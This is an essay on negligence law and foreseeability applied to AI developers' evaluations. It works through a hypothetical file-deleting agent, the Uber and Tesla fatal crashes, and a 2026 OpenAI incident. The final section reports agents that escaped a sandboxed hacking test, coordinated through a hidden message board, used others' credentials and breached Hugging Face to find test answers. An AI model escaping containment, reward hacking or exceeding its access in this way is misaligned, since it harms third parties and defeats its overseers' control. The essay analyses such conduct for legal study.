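# Should AI developers and deployers be judged by what their own tests showed?

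## Foreseeability in law and what AI evaluations measure

In the law of negligence, someone who causes harm usually has to pay for it only if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated harm of that kind. Lawyers call this requirement foreseeability. Developers build or train AI systems, and deployers use them in a product, service or organisation. Both run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what a system can do and how it tends to behave. The results record what a company knew before something went wrong. It is an open question how much weight a court should give that record when deciding what the company should have foreseen.

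Suppose a developer builds an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, and sells it to accounting firms to tidy their archives. Before release, the agent completes 94 of 100 tasks in a file-management test with a pass mark of 90. In 500 supervised trial runs, it never deletes a file that its instructions protect. Halfway through a job at one firm, the backup disk fills up, which never happened in the trials, and the agent makes room by erasing seven years of a client's tax records. No copy survives, and rebuilding the records costs the client $400,000. The client sues the firm and the developer. Both reply that nothing in the tests suggested this could happen.

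### What the client has to prove

The client must prove that there was a loss, that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss falls within the scope of liability, which most American courts still call proximate cause. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how US state courts examine foreseeability at the duty, breach and proximate cause stages. Foreseeability serves a different purpose at each stage.

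The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care to someone in the plaintiff's position. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall and explode, which led to the injury of Helen Palsgraf, a distant bystander. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because she stood outside the zone of foreseeable danger. William Andrews argued in dissent that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that the jury should consider foreseeability when deciding proximate cause. American courts still disagree. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states do, often as the most important factor.

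An earlier case, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), bears more directly on the developer. A car wheel collapsed, and the court held that the carmaker owed a duty of care to people who had not bought from it. According to the headnote in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, the duty rests partly on the maker's knowledge that others will use the product "without new tests". An accounting firm that installs an agent is in much the same position as Buick's customers, since it is unlikely to repeat the developer's trials. But *MacPherson* concerned danger to life and limb. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the general duty of care covers harm to people and property, while duties about other kinds of injury are more limited. A court might class erased data as a purely financial loss and find no duty of care.

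To decide breach, a jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, lists three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Zipursky (2009) explains in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* that the word "foreseeable" matters because the jury should use the likelihood a reasonable person would have perceived at the time, which may differ a good deal from the likelihood that hindsight suggests.

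Whether someone was negligent doesn't depend on the precise injury. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The damages differ enormously, but the friends are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Likewise, if the accounting firm was careless to let an agent work on an archive without a second copy, it was just as careless on the nights when nothing went missing.

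To prove factual causation, the client must show that the loss would not have happened without the breach, whether or not the loss was foreseeable. If the missing precaution was a clerk's approval before each deletion, the claim may fail because the clerk, facing hundreds of requests a day, would have approved this one without reading it.

Scope of liability limits the defendant's responsibility to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Zipursky gives the classic example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which she drops on someone's foot. The father was negligent, and the injury would not have happened otherwise, but he is not liable for it because his act was negligent only in that the gun might go off. Zipursky points out that a child dropping a heavy object is foreseeable, so a harm can be foreseeable and still fall outside the scope of liability.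 Similarly, if giving the agent access to the tax records was careless only because the agent might leak them, the firm could argue that it is not liable to the client for their destruction.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

Judges have long tied foreseeability to what a reasonable person would expect. Owen (2009) quotes the English judge Baron Pollock, who wrote in 1850 that no defendant should answer for "consequences which no reasonable man would expect to follow from his conduct". A defendant therefore cannot escape liability by showing that it never thought of the danger. Courts look at what it knew or should have known.

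Actual knowledge is what the defendant knew, whether from tests or any other source. The developer of the record-deleting agent knows what its trial logs contain and what customers have told its support desk, so a complaint from another customer whose files had vanished would count even if every trial had gone well. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats the defendant as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. For example, a court could easily treat the developer as knowing that disks fill up.

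How much inquiry is reasonable depends on who the defendant is. Zipursky cites a comment in the *Restatement* that reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is. Manufacturers face a stricter standard. A jury charge from New Jersey Courts treats them as knowing information that was "reasonably available or obtainable", and holds them to the standard of an expert who keeps up with scientific advances. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court required an asbestos manufacturer to warn of dangers that reasonable foresight would reveal. The court measured that foresight by the company's status as an expert and its duty to test the product, according to the course outline in NYU Law's *Products Liability* (2014), so a company in that position gains little by not running a test.

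### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, put the weighing of risk against precaution into algebra. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke from a pier in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed it below the waterline. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Was its owner at fault for the attendant's absence? Hand answered that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

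B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger rises when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, but that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He considered it fair to require an attendant during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour.

Suppose that having a clerk approve every deletion costs the accounting firm $2,000 a year in staff time (B), and that the loss of the tax records comes to $400,000 (L). Under the formula, the firm should take this precaution if the foreseeable probability of such a loss (P) exceeds 2,000/400,000, or 0.5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is $4,000 and the firm should have paid for the clerk; at 0.1 per cent, it is $400 and the firm was entitled to save the money. An accountant can establish B and L without much trouble, so the two sides will dispute P. The defendants' best evidence on P is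 the 500 clean trial runs, although these are weaker evidence that such a loss is rare than they seem.

Some computer scientists have tried to automate the calculation. In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) imagine a driverless car approaching a child who runs into the road after a ball. On a quiet residential street, they put the burden of stopping at 28,000 units of cost and the expected loss from carrying on at 1,162,965. On a busy highway, an abrupt stop could kill the car's passengers, so the burden rises to 1,878,000 against an expected loss of 868,190. They call the accident foreseeable on the street and unforeseeable on the highway. Under the *Restatement*, however, foreseeable likelihood is an input to the formula, and the result is a finding about breach. A court could well call the highway accident foreseeable and still find no negligence,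 because no precaution that would have prevented it was worth the burden.

### How the description changes the answer

Even when both sides agree on the evidence, whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how someone describes it. The standard teaching example is *United Novelty v. Daniels*, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi decided in 1949. William Daniels, a machinist who was still legally a minor, was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a room eight feet by ten, where a gas heater was burning. On the plaintiffs' theory, a rat under the machine got soaked in petrol, ran to the heater and caught fire, and the petrol vapour exploded. Daniels died. His family won at trial, and the employer appealed, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the rat.

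The court upheld the verdict. In the passages that Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* reproduces, it attributed the negligence to the combination of petrol and an open flame, and called what ignited the vapour "incidental except as illustrating the range of foreseeability". The event seems freakish when described as a burning rat, but anyone would fear an explosion of petrol vapour near a flame.

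The opinion also makes a point that matters for companies that write down their safety concerns. The employer's witnesses insisted that they had repeatedly told staff not to use petrol. The court took this as evidence that the employer expected staff to use it, and added that an employer must enforce its safety rules as well as adopt them. *The Flaming Rat Case*, on the lawyers' blog Abnormal Use, argues that the judgment rests on those failures to warn and enforce, and that the rat was legally irrelevant. That reading fits the passages at least as well as the one taught in classrooms. Under either reading, the employer is liable for an explosion whose exact trigger it could not have guessed.

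Courts sometimes describe the foreseeable harm narrowly. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an English case, an asbestos-cement lid slipped into a cauldron of very hot liquid. Moisture in the lid turned to steam, and the eruption burned a man standing some distance away. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of event, so the man recovered no damages.

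Witt and Savige (2023) argue in *Foreseeability Conventions* that this is a general weakness of the concept, because an event becomes foreseeable when described abstractly and unforeseeable when described in detail. Their main example is a disaster in Buffalo in January 1959. Ice and current tore a badly moored grain ship from its dock. It struck another ship, and the two crashed into a drawbridge whose operator had gone to a tavern. The wreckage dammed the river and flooded industrial sites for three miles upstream. Nobody could have predicted that sequence, but people could have predicted that a loose ship might damage property along a swollen river. Witt and Savige think foreseeability still works as a test because lawyers and judges have developed conventions for recurring situations. Some conventions set how generally to describe the events, and others label a class of events foreseeable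 or unforeseeable.

Developers of general-purpose AI had no such convention in 2024. That year, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on these developers' liability. They also warned that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe an AI agent's failure in general terms and defendants to focus on the specific chain of events. Abungu thinks courts should favour broad categories when deciding whether a duty of care exists.

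### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests the best a system can do. Testers give it good tools and clear instructions, and they may allow several attempts and count a task as solved if any one of them works. Under that rule, an agent that succeeds in 30 per cent of single attempts has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, chance of solving a task in ten independent attempts. That figure is right for judging whether the agent can do the job at all, but it is badly misleading for someone about to run it once on live data.

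A propensity evaluation measures how often a system does something, such as exceed its permissions, in conditions meant to resemble ordinary use. Testers set up a situation, run the system through it many times and count the occurrences. The 500 supervised runs of the archive agent were a propensity evaluation. The measured rate was zero, but only for the situations the developer had thought to include, none of which involved a full disk.

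A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that developers can compare one system with another. It can measure capability or propensity. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems act as adversaries and search for inputs and circumstances that make a system fail. A red team that gets the agent to erase protected files has proved that this can happen and found one way to cause it. Because the team was searching for failures, it has not measured how often this happens in normal use. Developers publish some of their findings in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. An accounting firm that has read the card has actual knowledge of its contents, and a court may well treat a firm that never opened the card as if it had read it.

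A high capability score reveals little about misbehaviour. The archive agent failed six of its 100 tasks. It may have stopped each time and reported that it could not finish, or it may have deleted the wrong folder, but a scorer who marks tasks only as done or not done gives a zero either way. A success can also be harmful, since an agent can complete a tidy-up by destroying whatever was in the way. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, makes a related point about people, in whom intelligent behaviour and reasonable behaviour lie on different axes. Rane argues that most AI metrics track intelligent behaviour, and that the type of mistake may matter more than the number.

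Capability results are still relevant to negligence. If thorough testing shows that a system cannot carry out a harmful act, the act is hard to foresee. A high score shows only that the act is possible, which was already clear for deletion, since any agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones. In Hand's terms, capability tests help show how large the loss (L) might be and whether its probability (P) is above zero. Estimating P requires a propensity evaluation under conditions similar to those in which the harm occurred.

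### Three possible standards

Under the own-results standard, a court judges foreseeability by what the defendant's own evaluations showed. The archive agent never erased a protected file in testing, so by this standard its developer could not have foreseen the loss. Neither could the accounting firm, which ran no tests. If the agent had wiped a protected folder in one of the 500 runs, the loss would have been foreseeable to the developer, even if an engineer had logged the incident as a glitch. The standard is narrower than actual knowledge because it excludes what the defendant learned outside its evaluations, such as from a customer's complaint. Kraus and colleagues describe a similar approach among makers of driverless cars, who simulate events and treat what falls within the simulated bounds as foreseeable. If no simulation included a child chasing a ball, this approach classes a collision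 with the child as unforeseeable. Kraus and colleagues reject that outcome because any driver should anticipate the child.

Under the reasonable-testing standard, foreseeability depends on what reasonable evaluations would have shown, whether or not the defendant ran them. This makes the standard a form of constructive knowledge. Suppose that after the loss an engineer replays the job 50 times with a full disk, and the agent erases records in six of the runs. The test would have exposed the problem, but the client must still persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have thought to run it without the engineer's hindsight. Full disks are common and the replay took an afternoon, so the client would probably succeed against the developer. Industry practice would also count, since van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety customs as strong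 evidence of negligence. Whether an accounting firm should have run the same test is much less clear.

The kind-of-harm standard makes a harm foreseeable if its general kind was, even if the route to it was not. It settles how specifically to describe the harm but not where the defendant's foresight should have come from, so a court could combine it with either of the other standards. It is easy to apply to the lost tax records. An agent with permission to delete files may destroy files that someone needs, and the firm and the developer could both have foreseen that without running any tests. The full disk, like the rat, was only the route to the harm. The standard would be harder to apply if the agent had filled the gap with invented tax records and the client had paid a fine for submitting them. The court would then have to decide whether false records are the same kind of harm as missing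 ones. Even where the harm was plainly foreseeable, the client would have to show that the clerk, or some other safeguard, was worth the cost.

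## Two road crashes: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Key Largo

Two fatal crashes show how these standards apply to real evidence. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. In both crashes, the car's sensors detected what was ahead, but the software did not brake in time and the person at the wheel was distracted by a phone. Uber's engineers had not designed their system for the situation in Tempe. Most of the evidence that Tesla knew of the danger came from drivers on the road and from regulators.

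### What the Uber car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs from Uber. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses them to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, and there was no crosswalk.

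| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
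| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared, even after she had been crossing the road for several seconds. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from the speed of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

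At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second while the software checked that the hazard was real or the human operator took over. The operator received no alert when that second began. When it ended, Uber allowed the software to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit her at 39 mph.

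The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favored its system, but Thatcham Research in Britain then re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

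### What test driving had told Uber

Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, far too few to measure how often a car will kill someone. Between September 2016 and the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents across its test sites with the software driving, and in none of them did a test car hit a person. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the test car struck a bent bollard, and in another, the operator hit a parked car while steering away from oncoming traffic. In the remaining two, a passer-by vandalised a stationary test car.

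That record is less reassuring than it looks, because operators had orders to take over in an emergency. When the software handled a pedestrian badly, the usual result would have been a takeover, not a collision. Uber also knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to teach them to watch for jaywalkers, though the company had not prepared its software for them. The median near the crash site also had four signs forbidding pedestrians to cross. Like the employer's warnings against petrol in *United Novelty*, the signs suggest that the city expected people to cross there anyway.

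Uber's main safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, and the company had reason to doubt that safeguard too. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for about a third of the driving time. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

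From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber's managers checked video from cameras inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But they seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times. In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It said that a new tablet had simplified the second person's job and that the smaller crews let it run more cars.

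### What the investigators and the prosecutors decided

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there; and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. It also concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations.

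A lawyer would read "anticipated" as close to a finding of foreseeability, but the NTSB does not decide who is liable. It looks for ways to prevent future accidents and doesn't have to ask whether a company owed someone a duty or whether a precaution was worth its cost. Federal law also bars its accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages over the matters they cover. Herzberg's relatives would have had to prove the same facts from Uber's logs, documents and witnesses. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks, and no civil trial followed.

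In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Uber's employee, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Criminal negligence requires a much worse failure than civil negligence, so Polk's decision is weak evidence of whether Uber would have won a civil suit.

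### The evidence against Tesla

Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. George McGee was using it in his 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, and the crash killed Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

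Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025 Beth Bloom, a federal judge in southern Florida, issued the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), deciding which claims could go to trial. At summary judgment a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so the order shows what a jury could reasonably find but doesn't prove that events happened that way. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She allowed the claims that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings.

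Those two claims were in strict liability, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove a lack of reasonable care. Foreseeability still mattered because, under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The plaintiffs therefore needed to show that Tesla could foresee drivers relying on Autopilot too much and in the wrong places.

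Their most striking evidence came from McGee's own car. In the three months he owned it, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but gave him no further training and did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

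The plaintiffs also relied on a warning from the NTSB. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the agency recommended in 2017 that six carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not reply. Its owner's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere, including Card Sound Road. According to the plaintiffs' experts, General Motors had already restricted its competing system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself.

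Some of the other evidence is weaker on this point because it dates from after the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla recalled cars in response. This supports the claim that the design was defective, but it can't show what Tesla knew in April 2019.

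### Tesla's defence

Tesla blamed McGee alone. He admitted that he had looked down, that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he knew driving safely was his job. He had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and the car had displayed a message that it would not brake. Tesla said its emergency braking was meant to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a parked one, and that no other car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. It also cited industry guidance that left drivers to decide when and where to use such systems.

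Tesla's best argument was that the crash could have happened without Autopilot, since people drop phones in ordinary cars and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that no specific study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers. She also agreed that it would be speculative to claim McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot.

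Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. A jury could infer from this and the expert evidence that the design had made him complacent, and that he would probably have been paying more attention if Tesla had dealt with it. Tesla had done better in earlier cases. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary*, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so they could not be blamed for trusting the car.

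Bloom also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. She found enough evidence that Tesla knew of Autopilot's dangers to send the claim to a jury (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash*).

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025). McGee had already settled a separate claim. The verdict makes Tesla legally responsible for part of the harm, which no NTSB report could do. But juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight this one put on the strikeouts, the NTSB's warning or the name "Autopilot".

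Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. At the end of August, Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. In October, according to Electrek, she sanctioned Tesla for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case. On 20 February 2026 she upheld the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it.

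Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where several outside groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. If the court agrees, it will overturn the $200 million punitive award but could leave the compensation in place. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants the whole verdict set aside, arguing that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

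The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). Tesla had already argued for the same limit, citing a pre-trial agreement, according to Electrek (2026). The limit would reduce the $200 million in punitive damages to a little under $130 million if it were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation. No report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026.

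### Field data as notice

Lawyers say that a company is on notice of a danger when it has information that would lead a reasonable company to act or investigate. That information often comes from field data, which include logs from products in use, customers' complaints, accident reports and letters from regulators. When a system depends on human attention, field data can reveal what tests miss. A professional test driver who knows that someone may review the video is a poor guide to how a commuter will behave after three months of uneventful trips. Uber's experience suggests that even paid operators become inattentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at spotting failures as an automated system becomes more reliable, so a car that does well in testing may make its drivers less careful.

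Field data have weaknesses too. McGee's 23 strikeouts are the record of one driver, singled out because of a fatal crash. How strong a warning they were depends on how many other drivers had similar records and how many of those drivers crashed. If thousands of owners ignored the chimes, Tesla had a design problem that it could hardly miss. If McGee was exceptional, the logs are better evidence that Tesla should have suspended him than that it should have redesigned Autopilot.

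A company can also hold data that nobody has read. Uber had video of Vasquez that no supervisor seems to have watched, and a strikeout on a Tesla server may never have reached an engineer. It is debatable whether unread data count as actual knowledge, but they are easily constructive knowledge, since the company built the recording system and only had to look. Warnings about other companies' products can count too. The NTSB published its findings on Tesla's Williston crash before Herzberg died, so Uber could have learned about inattentive drivers from them as well as from its own cameras.

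### The three standards applied

Under the own-results standard, the answer in Tempe depends on what counts as a result. If a court looked only at the 37 crashes and incidents, Uber could say that its software had never hit a pedestrian. If the court also counted what operators encountered during test drives, the results showed repeatedly that people cross where there is no crosswalk. The second reading is better, because those drives were the evaluation and the operators were there partly to report unusual events. Both readings omit the plainest evidence. Uber's engineers had written software that gave jaywalkers no goal, and they could have known that from the design without any test drives.

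Judging Tesla only by its own test results would leave out most of the evidence in the Key Largo case. The strikeout log and the regulator's letter are not structured tests. The German survey comes closest, but it tested what drivers believed, not how the car or its driver behaved. A court limited to Tesla's evaluations would have had to ignore 23 recorded warnings about the driver who crashed.

Under the reasonable-testing standard, Uber would probably lose. It already had motorised dummies and a closed course, so it could have sent a dummy across the road away from a crosswalk at little cost. The result is less certain than it seems, because the software might have passed that test with an ordinary dummy. It could predict a crossing when it classified a pedestrian consistently, but it failed with a woman pushing a bicycle. The plaintiffs would have had to argue that reasonable testers vary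 what pedestrians carry or push, which is fair to expect for driving on city streets.

For Tesla, the equivalent test would have meant lending cars to ordinary drivers for a few months and counting how often they ignored the warnings. This would very likely have exposed some misuse. To help establish causation, the test would also have needed a comparison group driving without Autopilot, and Cummings conceded that she did not have evidence from such a comparison.

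The Tempe case is simple under the kind-of-harm standard, because it is foreseeable that a self-driving car may hit someone crossing the road, and the changing classifications were only how that harm came about. Key Largo is harder. Describing the harm as a distracted driver killing someone does not connect the death to Tesla's design, since that is equally foreseeable in a car without Autopilot. The plaintiffs had to describe it as a collision caused by a driver who trusted Autopilot too much. That description is still general enough to cover a crash involving a dropped phone and a parked Tahoe, and the evidence that Tesla could foresee such a collision came from the strikeout logs and the NTSB's 2017 warning.

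## OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face, 2026

Unlike Uber and Tesla, which had put their cars on public roads, OpenAI caused harm in July 2026 during a test that it had tried to seal off from the outside world. The test measured how well its models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this, and the company did not find out until a week after the breach had ended. In the two months before the breach, however, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents doing some of the same things on a smaller scale. Those incidents may have made the breach foreseeable, even though no evaluation had measured the danger.

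### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its August technical report, OpenAI explains that it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. To contain them, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access.

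Two models took part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other abilities, and did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with more safeguards. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

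The agents were cheating on ExploitGym, which gives credit for a working attack on an assigned target. An agent that finds the solution elsewhere can get the credit without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI writes that it has studied the problem for a decade and that every current leading language model has it.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's report. The right-hand column lists what OpenAI's staff noticed at the time, because the company reconstructed much of the rest from logs afterwards.

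| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to reach the internet and failed | OpenAI mentions nothing |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared service | OpenAI mentions nothing |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and some used other people's Hugging Face accounts | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
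| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the shared service | Nothing until 5 July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed under the agents' activity | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down |
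| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Leaders of incident response did not grasp that the message board existed or mattered |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI mentions nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
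| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly | |

The first signs came during training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the notes formed a message board. In late May an internal team noticed that agents were getting onto the internet without permission, which is the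 earliest that OpenAI says anyone there knew. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next.

The alert of 27 June is the most damaging entry. The responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the shared service to talk to one another and to reach other parts of the network, which is in outline the explanation OpenAI published two months later. The advice was to let the run continue, even though the responders had investigated the alarm and seen the agents working outside their assigned task. The advice is easier to understand given that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so alarms about it can look false.

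A week later OpenAI did interrupt its tests. After the outage it removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. It then restarted the tests. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a weakness OpenAI had not known about.

OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board is believable, but it is a weaker defence than it might seem, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their duties. The responders had known about the board since 27 June. OpenAI might answer that no single employee knew all the relevant facts, and American courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees knew. That disagreement matters most when a claim requires actual knowledge. In a negligence case, the client, customer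 or victim could argue instead that a reasonable company would have combined the information.

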